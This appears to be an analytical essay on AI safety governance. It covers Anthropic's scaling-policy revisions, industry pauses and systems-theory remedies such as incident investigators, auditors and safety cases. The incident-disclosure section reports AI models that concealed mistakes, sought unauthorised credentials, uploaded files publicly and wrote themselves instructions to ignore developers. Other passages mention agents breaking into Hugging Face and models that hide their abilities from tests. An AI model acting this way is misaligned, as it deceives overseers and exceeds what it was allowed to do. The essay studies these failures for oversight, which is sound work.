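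| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Tracks the danger better |

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the exceptions grew. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds the strongest safeguards only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

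Anthropic could defend each change on its own, but together they shifted the burden of proof. The company once had to justify lowering its safeguards because of competitors, but now it waits for a reason to raise them. A similar shift occurred at NASA before the Challenger launch.

The timing of one change also looks like drift. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, defined as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the requirement to argue in detail that the company had dealt with the risks of crossing it. The remaining threshold was for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold.

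Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also found that no single company could implement some of the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

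Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any more effective ones that a competitor used, if the cost was similar. The new risk reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause very likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

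Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that ending the experiment is better than pretending it works, but considers its end a serious loss. He thinks the policy now contains "only statements of intent", so outsiders can only decide whether to trust the company's leaders.

The test that Barkett and colleagues propose gives a mixed result. The difficulty of measuring thresholds was new information about safety, which suggests learning. But according to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", a cause that the test associates with drift. The test can't fully separate learning from drift here, because a company may learn from its rivals' behaviour that acting alone achieves less than it had hoped.

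In STAMP's terms, version 3.0 weakened a constraint, the pause commitment that limited what the company could do, and strengthened feedback through risk reports, which describe what the company has done and why. Rasmussen would probably welcome the reports because they make the safety boundary more visible. But that visibility protects people only if developers stay within the boundary, and for most future safeguards Anthropic has left that decision to its own judgment. The revisions are good evidence that Anthropic's commitments have drifted, but much weaker evidence that its practices have.

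### Pauses and calls for slower development

In 2026, companies also moved toward safer practice. OpenAI paused in July and August, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. By then, Anthropic's policy allowed it to pause but no longer implied that it had to.

These decisions show that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI's July pause is the weakest example of counter-pressure, because the company acted only after its model for long tasks had failed, and even a drifting organisation usually reacts to a failure. The August pause in Astra's development came after a warning from tests, and no particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Delaying work before a failure is harder, because managers can't point to the accident they prevented.

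Like the safety campaigns Rasmussen described, a single pause moves practice away from the safety boundary without changing the pressures that push it back. When work resumes, the developer still has computing bills and competitors, and staff may have to make up for lost time. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical staff to alignment work could outlast the pause, provided they don't move back when a rival releases a stronger model.

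In September, Amodei called for slower development to reduce the competitive pressure. If every frontier developer had to wait, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. The race experiment gives some reason for hope, because players were less likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just played safe. But those players saw their rival's choice after every round. AI companies can't easily check what their competitors are training, and the antitrust suit over the leaders' statements gives them a reason to say less to one another.

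Outsiders can judge a pause by whether the company resumes because its safeguards have passed new tests or because a competitor has released a new model. They don't need to settle whether the company wants a pause because it is already ahead.

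## Turning the analysis into governance recommendations

Developers' public documents don't specify who may order a pause or on what evidence, so outsiders can hardly judge one. An analyst who finds this gap as a blank entry in a table can turn it into a recommendation that an auditor can check.

### From a blank entry to an audit

In the control structure that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, the developer can pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops "sufficiently". The corresponding constraint requires the developer to detect and correct any mismatch between a model's abilities and its safeguards.

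No one could yet prove a violation of this constraint, because it sets no deadline and gives no way to measure "sufficiently". A testable requirement might read: *within four hours of credible evidence that a model in use can do something its safeguards were not built for, the company must limit the model to work that the safeguards cover.* The four-hour limit is only an illustration, and a company would have to set its own based on how quickly the model could do serious damage. For a fast agent, only an automatic halt might be quick enough.

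The company then needs to make someone responsible for the requirement. Suppose it appoints a model safety officer, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The officer needs to meet Ashby's four conditions for control, and an auditor should check that each one is met.

| Condition | Duty or power | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The officer must meet the four-hour limit, whatever the lost revenue | The written appointment; whether the officer's pay depends on launches |
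| Means | The officer can restrict any model without an executive's consent | A live test of the officer's permissions |
| Feedback | Serious alerts, new test results and staff reports go straight to the officer | The time from each alert to the officer's decision |
| Process model | The officer keeps a list of the abilities each safeguard was built to handle | Whether the list matches the version of the model now in use |

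Past records may prove little, because real mismatches should be rare. Suppose an auditor picks 30 past cases at random and finds that the officer met the deadline every time. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.095, or almost 10 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 cases without a failure. Unannounced drills, in which the auditor plants evidence of a mismatch and times the response, are a quicker way to find out whether the arrangement works.

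Appointing an officer can also create a new fault if everyone else stops watching. Executives could keep the power to overrule an officer who restricts a harmless model, provided each decision to overrule is in writing and the board sees their reasons.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

This repair doesn't change the AI model. In 2022, Dobbe argued for such repairs in general, drawing seven lessons from Leveson's work and pairing each with a strategy.

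| Lesson | Strategy | Application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system | Police can use a statistically "fair" crime-prediction model in a biased way |
| Chains of events can't fully explain accidents | Set constraints on people and institutions as well as machines | After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, one option was to limit where drivers could use Autopilot |
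| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down the conditions and assumptions that safety depends on | Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with no adequate check on the harm to them |
| Operators' errors come from their working environment | Align the beliefs of designers, operators and affected people | A test driver was looking at a phone when an Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but investigators also faulted Uber's supervision |
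| Reliable software can be unsafe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis | Large language models are so flexible that developers struggle to write safety requirements for them |
| Systems drift toward higher risk | Organise feedback through audits, investigations and reporting | People may behave differently before an audit, so audits should not be punitive |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture that balances safety with accountability | Staff need a fair process for judging risky acts, with a right of appeal |

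In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe applied these ideas to the first International AI Safety Report. The report concluded that technical methods for managing AI risk have serious limitations. It mentioned system safety as an approach that combines engineering with management, but left it out of the executive summary and recommendations. Dobbe objects to the report's treatment of safety as model reliability and even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If safety depends on the surrounding system, nobody can certify a model that has no fixed use.

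The criticism is partly about scope, since the experts had chosen to concentrate on technical methods. The nearest thing to a reply is a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which covers both technical and non-technical risk management. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities, includes "system safety assessment". Both are closer to Dobbe's position, though Dobbe may not have influenced them, since others had reached similar views. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has moved from the safe use of AI to "safe AI" and argue that it should move back. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, treats safety as continuing work for institutions rather than a technical problem that someone will eventually solve.

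Technical research still matters to the control structure, because a model that recognises tests or hides its abilities gives even a well-run company misleading test results, which better procedures can't correct. Carlucci and colleagues describe their methods as a complement to model testing, a position that is easier to defend than Dobbe's stronger claim.

Officials may also be unfamiliar with the approach. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise machine learning systems for government. The interviewees' accounts included no explicit safety constraints, control structures or drift. The researchers started from the hypothesis that systems theory was the right approach, so they were bound to count its absence as a gap. Even so, a regulator that adopted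 these methods would probably have to train its staff first.

### An independent technical authority

Safety staff at an AI company may see a danger but lack the authority to act on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only recommend safeguards. An independent technical authority inside the company, like NASA's, would fix this problem.

Evidence from other industries supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. In the Vioxx study, the FDA's drug surveillance office had the same weakness. NASA tried the remedy but dismantled the authority it had created before anyone could tell whether the remedy worked.

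The authority could make matters worse if product teams came to see safety as somebody else's job. It would also be weak if the chief executive could cut its budget or replace its head. It would be better for the board's safety committee to fund the authority and appoint its head. The committee would then get technical advice from people who don't work for the executives it oversees. OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release, particularly needs such advice.

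### A no-blame incident investigator

Companies now investigate most of their own incidents, and competitors may never learn what they find. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, proposes copying air crash investigators. Britain has had an official body to investigate air crashes since 1915. Such investigators look for causes at every level, from the machine to the regulator. They involve everyone concerned but keep control of their findings, and they do not assign blame or liability. Macrae contrasts this with governance that looks for someone to blame, punishes them and keeps the process secret.

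Aviation's safety record makes the model attractive, although aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same century. The record with AI is less encouraging. US investigators examined the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, but Tesla did not acknowledge their recommendations. Investigators provide feedback but cannot compel a response, so another body must have that power. One simple rule would require developers to accept each recommendation or publicly explain why they rejected it.

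OpenAI took a voluntary step in this direction in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's models had concealed mistakes, looked for unauthorised credentials and uploaded files to public websites. An unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore developers' messages. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a case, and anyone overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases take longer. The company still decides how to classify each case.

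An outside investigator would have to choose which incidents to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitoring produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months, or six or seven a day. They also quote Anthropic's admission that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. An outside investigator could therefore investigate the most serious incidents and check a sample of the rest.

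The main danger of a no-blame system is that it could protect a negligent company. US law addresses this in transport by keeping investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages while letting courts use the underlying facts. An AI investigator would need the same separation from the agencies that impose fines. It would also need a legal right to question employees, so that they could speak without having to guess whether they might lose their jobs for it.

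### A safety management system

Some safety duties have no owner because nobody has listed them in one place. A *safety management system* is a company-wide arrangement for assigning such duties, finding and controlling hazards, and learning from incidents. MIT's *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology* (2025) proposes a four-part system for US veterans' hospitals, supported by a shared information system: culture and policy, hazard control, management of daily operations, and continuous learning. At an AI developer, a safety management system would assign someone to maintain the rules on what agents may do and trigger a review of the monitors whenever a new model replaced an old one.

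International aviation rules require airlines to have safety management systems, so the idea is well established, but a company can take years to build one. After the death in 2018, Uber promised a safety management system for its test cars within five years. Macrae points out that Uber's manufacturing partner expected to deploy self-driving cars at large scale in about the same time. A frontier developer might go through many generations of models in that time, so it would have to start with the most dangerous activities.

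Such a system usually goes wrong when staff fill in forms but keep working as before. OpenAI says that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, informs its approach to frontier risks. A certificate under such a standard can show that a company has procedures and follows them, but not that they are strong enough for a particular model. Regulators should therefore not accept a certificate in place of tests and drills.

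### Leading indicators and two-tier disclosure

A written safety framework doesn't show whether staff still have time to follow it. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that developers regularly report measures that could reveal drift, such as exceptions and review capacity. They also recommend reporting the share of agents' activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to an intervention, and sample checks of review quality.

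Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a week and reviewers have 500 hours to review them, which is 30 minutes per change. If the agents submit three times as many changes and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets 10 minutes, but the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every change.

The support from other industries is limited, since the Bhopal example rests on hindsight and NASA's indicators on a simulation.

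Managers can also improve a number without improving safety. A company could shorten its average response time by deleting the alerts that take longest to investigate. An auditor should read response times together with coverage and check which alerts the company has deleted. For each indicator, someone must decide in advance what level requires action.

Publishing all of this would help attackers find weak points. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two tiers, with summary or redacted figures for the public and the full data for a designated auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor could be a government AI safety institute or a private firm. This would fix the problem of the company filtering information before anyone with authority sees it. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR this kind of access to the private version of its August report.

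Confidential access does not guarantee that the auditor will understand the data. The SEC misjudged Bear Stearns despite daily reports. A private auditor that depends on the developer for its fees may also hesitate to criticise it, as credit rating agencies did with the banks that paid them. A government or an industry-wide fund could choose and pay the auditor instead. The law should also require the auditor to alert the regulator when an indicator passes its limit. Otherwise the auditor could learn of a danger through the secret tier and have no power to stop it.

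### What companies adopted in late 2026

OpenAI has begun to adopt the *safety case* from aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The developer has to make this argument before training continues, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in older industries will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

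People who write a safety case can also convince themselves that the system is safe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and the official inquiry found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. OpenAI could reduce this risk by paying outside reviewers to argue that its system is unsafe.

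OpenAI added staged reviews in November. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. During research, models train without a live internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop fills in part of the blank entry on pauses, because the company has decided in advance how to respond to this one kind of evidence. Reviews at each stage make it harder to release a model too early, but they do less about a model that becomes unsafe after it has passed, unless the company also says who can send it back a stage.

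OpenAI's embedded evaluators add outside feedback. The rules include cooling-off periods, which matter because an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism. The arrangement remains voluntary, so the company could end it after an unwelcome report.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes to make several of these measures compulsory. Besides observing the waiting period for stronger models, frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

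The evaluators resemble the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear plants. The commission rotates its inspectors so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect, and an AI law could require the same for evaluators. Such evaluators would fix a fault in feedback, because the company could no longer decide whether to invite them back.

US agencies can learn that a model is dangerous, but they have no clear legal power to stop a developer from building it. A power to block training would close this gap in authority. Drug regulation is a precedent for requiring permission first, although it also shows that refusals can do harm. The Fable order shows what can happen when officials act on thin evidence and unclear legal power. A statute should therefore state what evidence justifies a block, how long the block lasts before a review, and where the developer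 can appeal.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* overlaps with Amodei's plan. It calls for public bodies to evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments, and for both joint action by developers and government intervention to control the pace. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI suggested shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Common thresholds would weaken the competitive pressure behind drift, but OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

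According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that comes to serve the industry it oversees. Applied to a company's own proposal, it suggests the company wants rules that protect it from competitors.

This suspicion has some basis. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* predicts that monitoring that adds 20 percent to computing overhead during development will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A rich company can absorb the extra computing more easily than a new one. The leading developers also know most about the technology, so legislators may let them write the tests. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, would benefit if investors thought fewer rivals could enter the market.

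However, a proposal can serve its author's interests and still make people safer. A more useful question is who would bear the burden of each rule. The waiting period would fall first on whichever company has the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. An incident investigator would do little to keep out new companies. The objection is strongest against the power to block training, because officials who relied on the leading companies for their criteria could approve those companies' methods and reject a newcomer's.

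Legislators can limit this danger by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier and by publishing the criteria for approval. They should also fund the regulator from general taxation, to avoid the FDA's problem with user fees. These precautions would make the plan more expensive for the public and slower to start.

| Fault | Remedy | Status in early December 2026 | Remaining gap |
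|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody clearly has the duty to pause a model | A named officer with a deadline and the power to act | OpenAI has an automatic stop for some training | No publicly named role for restricting models already in use |
| Executives can overrule safety staff | An independent technical authority | OpenAI's advisory group recommends; a board committee can halt a release | The committee needs technical advice from outside management |
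| Lessons from incidents stay inside the company | A no-blame investigator | Transport investigators examine some self-driving crashes; OpenAI publishes some incidents voluntarily | No right to question a developer's staff or demand a response |
| Safety duties and rules have no owner | A safety management system | OpenAI cites a voluntary international standard | Procedures on paper may not match daily work |
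| Drift goes unnoticed | Leading indicators | Proposed by Carlucci and colleagues | No agreed levels that require action |
| Companies filter what overseers see | Two-tier disclosure to an auditor | METR has had voluntary access at some companies | No general legal duty to share operating data; auditors may depend on developers |
| Work continues unless someone proves it dangerous | Safety cases and staged reviews | OpenAI is introducing both | The company judges its own case |
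| Officials see a danger but cannot stop training | A legal power to block it | Proposed by Amodei | Criteria, appeals and independent funding |
| A company that stops alone loses ground | Shared thresholds | Proposed by OpenAI | No agreed measure; antitrust risk |

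## Limits of the control model for politics and companies

The remedies for AI oversight assume that someone sets a limit, someone else enforces it, and the company either stays within it or breaks it. This assumption often holds in engineering, where people share a goal. Everyone who worked on the Mars lander, for example, wanted it to land safely. In politics, people dispute the limit itself, and the companies subject to it help write it.

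### Who decides what counts as a loss

A thermostat works by comparing the room's temperature with a *set point*, the temperature its owner chose. A society has no single owner to choose its set point. People who agree on every fact about an AI model may still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical research.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the history of car safety to illustrate the problem. The American car industry once promoted safety through "engineering, education and enforcement". Education and enforcement were meant to improve drivers, and engineering meant better roads, so the design of the car itself could not count as a safety problem. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued for counting losses that the industry had dismissed, such as harm to pedestrians and injuries to passengers thrown against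 the inside of the car. An engineer could have analysed the industry's list of losses perfectly without ever thinking of the seat belt. Kroll and colleagues want the definition of a loss to be open to democratic discussion.

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI but reject concern about hypothetical future systems as a distraction from harm to people who are already marginalised. Carlucci and colleagues use the same model to study how people might lose control of AI agents. That danger looks less hypothetical since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the two groups would still start with different losses and so model different control structures.

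Leveson has never claimed that safety overrides everything else. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the safest chemical plant is one that nobody builds. Safety limits how an organisation may pursue its mission, so people have to decide how much risk is acceptable. This requires risk analysis and ways to reach consensus among groups with unequal power.

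This reply only partly succeeds. STPA begins with a written list of losses, so other people can object to it. But any stakeholder can add a loss, so the list becomes long and stays unranked. In the Vioxx study, both harm from a drug and lack of treatment counted as losses, but the model did not determine how much of one to accept to avoid the other.

### The Dutch welfare study

For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, Íñigo de Troya and colleagues at TU Delft invited people other than engineers to help draw a control structure. They studied Avola, software that a Dutch city uses to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written law as a set of rules and makes a recommendation, and a caseworker decides. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms, which is supposed to help citizens hold the government to account.

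Eight people took part: four city employees, two staff of campaign groups, and two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between residents and the city. Six of them attended three-hour mapping workshops. Each marked up a map that the study team had drafted, mainly from the register, and the team then merged the six versions.

| Group | Added to the map | Questions or explanations |
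|---|---|---|
| City employees | The aldermen, who commission both Avola and the register, and the political bodies above them | Explained that the aldermen rely on risk assessments when they approve or reject a system |
| Campaign groups | Complaints through the data protection authority, the AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman | Who carried out the risk assessments, when, and do they cover the current version? |
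| Ombudsman's staff | Counsellors and youth support organisations | Do residents know which data the city uses? Which department handles requests for information? |

The register recorded only that the city had completed two risk assessments. With the city's help, de Troya and colleagues read the one on fundamental rights. The form asked how the city measured Avola's errors, and the answer was that they were so marginal "that no number can be attached to it". The researchers found no evidence of rights violations, but they described how one might go unnoticed. In their scenario, an out-of-date record leads Avola to recommend a refusal, and the caseworker trusts the software because it appears simply to apply the law. The applicant complains, but the city treats the complaint as a single case, so nobody looks for a pattern or asks the supplier for a correction.

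The ombudsman's staff added the least and objected to the exercise itself. One said the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said their work was about the human interest, which was "a completely different way of thinking" from looking at systems. The researchers agree that a map cannot tell a person's story. But one of these two participants suggested the out-of-date record, so someone who dislikes the method can still improve the result.

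The study supports including more people in the analysis, although it was small. No welfare applicants took part, and the researchers carried out the rest of the STPA. The additions were compatible, so nobody had to make the hardest decisions, such as whether wrongly refusing an applicant was worse than wrongly paying one.

### Companies that influence their controllers

Unlike a valve, a company can lobby its regulator, choose what to disclose and offer the regulator's staff better jobs. Leveson's hierarchy for American industry includes lobbying in the feedback that reaches Congress. Lobbyists do bring information, as sensors do, but they also want to change the rule and so have a stake in how Congress responds.

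According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the 737 MAX's new software had performed well in a military tanker and that this was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots did not learn about the differences. Boeing's argument gave regulators misleading feedback and helped the company avoid closer scrutiny.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, describes how a company might adapt to a law on high-risk AI. In the example, the law requires audits of any system that makes hiring decisions. The company divides its system into a filter, a recommender, a human reviewer and a final check, each of which falls below the legal threshold, but the system as a whole still discriminates. Smaller companies that can't afford this arrangement leave the market. Paz writes that such patterns recur but documents no real case, so the scenario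 shows only how evasion could work.

A defender of STAMP can answer that its broad definition of control already covers such behaviour. Leveson and colleagues regard all behaviour as at least partly controlled by its social context. An analyst can therefore draw an arrow from the company to the legislature, label it a control action and ask how it might create a hazard.

Drawing that arrow can usefully show that one party supplies both a regulator's evidence and its budget, as drug companies do for the FDA. But if every influence counts as control, a regulator that controls a company looks much like one that the company has captured, since each diagram has two boxes with arrows in both directions. To tell them apart, the analyst needs to know what each side wants, what it knows and what it can do if the other refuses. The same problem arose in the OpenAI board crisis, where the board's formal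 authority did not show how much power it had. STAMP's broad definition of control therefore mostly names strategic behaviour without explaining it.

### What economics and political science explain better

Economists start with what each side wants. Foster and Warren's *From classical to progressive liberalism* summarises the classic model of delegation, in which a politician gives an official discretion because the official has information the politician lacks. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that lets a company choose its own safeguards.

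In a simplified version, the right strength of safeguards depends on a fact θ about the AI model. The company knows θ, but the regulator knows only its average and its variance, σ². The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the actual safeguards and the right ones. If the regulator sets a rule based on the average, its expected loss is σ². If it leaves the choice to the company, which prefers safeguards weaker than the right ones by an amount b, its loss is b². The regulator should therefore delegate if

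b² < σ²

Suppose b is 2 and σ² is 9. The regulator's loss is 4 if it delegates and 9 if it sets a rule, so it leaves the decision to the company even though their interests differ. If the company's disclosures then reduce σ² to 3, the loss from a rule falls to 3, and the regulator sets a rule that removes the company's discretion.

A company that wants to keep its discretion therefore has a reason to keep the regulator uninformed. An analyst using STAMP would find the missing feedback and recommend a reporting channel, but the economic model predicts the company will report as little as it can. The regulator therefore also needs penalties for concealment or its own source of information. But companies have other motives too. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited METR to examine their monitoring, which the simple economic model would not predict.

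Political scientists ask why a controller has the powers it has. Terry Moe wrote in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes). He argued that interest groups fight over how an agency is built, and that opponents who cannot stop its creation try to weaken it. An agency may therefore lack a power because its supporters gave that power up to win the votes they needed. In California, the late amendments that narrowed whistleblower protection look like a gap in a control diagram but may have been part of such a bargain. If so, pointing out the gap to legislators will not persuade them to close it.

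Political scientists also test beliefs about structure that an analyst might take for granted. After the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the nuclear meltdown in Japan, policymakers reorganised the regulators involved, believing that an agency performs worse if it has duties besides regulation. Carrigan (2012) tested this common belief in *Structured to Fail?*.

The control model is better for practical detail. An economist can explain why a company might conceal a dangerous test result, but an engineer is more likely to ask who would have received the result, how quickly, and whether that person could have stopped the AI model.

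### Complexity and sudden change

After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called these *normal accidents*. On this view, extra safeguards add complexity and can make accidents more likely, so a developer that appoints safety officers, auditors and investigators may only create more ways for things to go wrong.

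Kolt and colleagues give reasons to think AI is a system of this kind. A model's average error in training falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Faults can also spread in unexpected ways. A model that writes insecure code tends to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Many products rely on the same few models, so one defect can affect them all at once. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when software that estimates house prices influences what buyers pay.

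Leveson and colleagues reply that Perrow treats all systems within an industry as equally complex, although engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Removing a hazard can make a system safer and simpler. For example, a developer that trains a model without an internet connection has fewer routes to monitor.

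The control model works well if one organisation designs the whole system. But nobody designed the economy in which hospitals, banks and software companies came to depend on the same AI models, and no single authority can end that shared dependence.

The critics' proposals are also close to the control model. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early and keep adapting to new information. Paz wants regulation to be "intervention" rather than "control", meaning mapping how people and institutions affect one another, simulating policies and revising them. Researchers at MIT did much of this for NASA and Vioxx, although they had only enough data to use their Vioxx models qualitatively. Complexity is therefore a strong objection to fixed rules, but a much weaker one to a control structure that people keep updating.

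Auditors need clear triggers and deadlines, but Kolt and colleagues argue that detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. They see advantages in laws that let regulators judge what evidence justifies action. The Fable order showed how that discretion can go wrong. Exact triggers seem best for dangers people already understand, with some discretion for new ones.

Kolt and colleagues argue for early action because the harm from waiting can grow much faster than the harm from an unnecessary restriction. If a flaw spreads to twice as many systems each week, waiting four weeks multiplies the number affected by 16, while four weeks of an unnecessary restriction do only about four times as much harm as one week. This reasoning holds only if the harm spreads that way, which officials may not know at the start. Kolt and colleagues suggest that officials look at how closely the AI system is connected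 to others.

### Whether analysts agree, and whether the method works

To check control analyses against one another, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, trained 30 safety practitioners in CAST and two other methods. The practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The researchers gave them a finished control structure and 17 contributory factors. For CAST, each practitioner had an hour to match the factors to channels in the structure and classify the failures. They repeated the exercise four weeks later.

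| Comparison | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0.8 is strong, 0 is no relationship) |
|---|---|
| CAST, between ten experienced practitioners | 0.49 |
| CAST, between each person's first and second attempts | 0.47 |
| The other two methods, between the same ten practitioners | 0.31 and 0.34 |

CAST did best of the three on agreement between people, but its score was far from strong. People's second attempts also differed substantially from their first. Specialists might agree more, since only two of the 30 participants had reported more than a low level of expertise in CAST beforehand. But a real analyst must also draw the control structure and find the factors, which leaves more room for disagreement. Classifying the failures was harder than placing them. Hulme and colleagues note that the categories had already been criticized for their engineering basis, and suggest developing new ones for social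 systems.

Published analyses show a similar pattern. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The two that used STAMP shared 65 percent of the causes they identified, against 38 percent for the two that used AcciMap, a method based on Rasmussen's work. Overlap between studies using different methods was as low as 8 percent. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and in an earlier experiment, reported in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, practitioners' results matched those of experts only weakly to moderately.

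Analyses that disagree can still be useful, because two people who find different real faults have together found more than either did alone, as in the Dutch workshops. But their combined list also includes both people's false alarms. Disagreement is a greater problem if a regulator relies on the result, because a company could hire several analysts and submit the map most favorable to it.

Outsiders can't easily check such a map because the necessary records are private. De Troya and colleagues could read the city's rights assessment only because the city cooperated, and Carlucci and colleagues had no comparable access to an AI company. No one has published a study showing that an AI company became safer after an analysis of this kind. This would be hard to show even with a good study, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence when catastrophes are rare. A more practical test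 would be to give an auditor a company's list of predicted failures and compare it with the next year's incidents.

Kroll and colleagues, who support the use of STAMP, warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. An analysis holds only within the boundary the analyst drew, and they think the danger of this mistake grows as the analysis becomes more detailed. A long report on a developer's coding agents might reassure its board even if the analyst never considered how customers use the model.

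An organisation can also change an analysis when it dislikes the result. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The risk department then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

STPA produces a list of dangers and requirements rather than a score, so nobody can "pass" it, but that gives little protection if executives treat the finished document as a certificate. Kroll and colleagues describe a better safeguard from the software industry. Some companies set an *error budget*, a limit on how much a service may fail, and leaders agree in advance to delay new features if the service exceeds it. Leaders can override the limit but must explain why in a written review. The standard textbook on the practice presents it as a way to remove politics from the decision.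 Kroll and colleagues reply that it only moves the politics to when leaders set the limit.

### Rights, consent and the separation of powers

Democracies deliberately restrain the institutions that act as controllers, and an engineer who modeled a democracy as a control system would see many of these restraints as flaws. Courts suspend agencies' orders, which delays control actions. A second legislative chamber repeats the work of the first. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in, which in a control diagram is an obstacle between a sensor and the process it measures. Each of these restraints could slow the oversight of AI.

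An analyst can include some of this in the model. De Troya and colleagues listed the inability to contest a decision as a separate loss, alongside the wrongful denial of benefits. A welfare system without an effective appeal is then unsafe by definition, even if it rarely makes mistakes. This works for any right that someone remembers to list. But once the violation of a right is one loss among several, an analyst may trade it against the others. A legal right is supposed to be harder to trade. For example, the warrant rule protects employers even when an immediate search would find a danger.

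Consent is harder to represent. Leveson's hierarchy begins with Congress and the state legislatures and has no level above them for voters. An analyst could add one, but voters would make poor controllers by Ashby's conditions, since most know little about AI and can act only every few years. An engineer would want to replace such a controller, but in a democracy voters' authority does not depend on how well informed they are.

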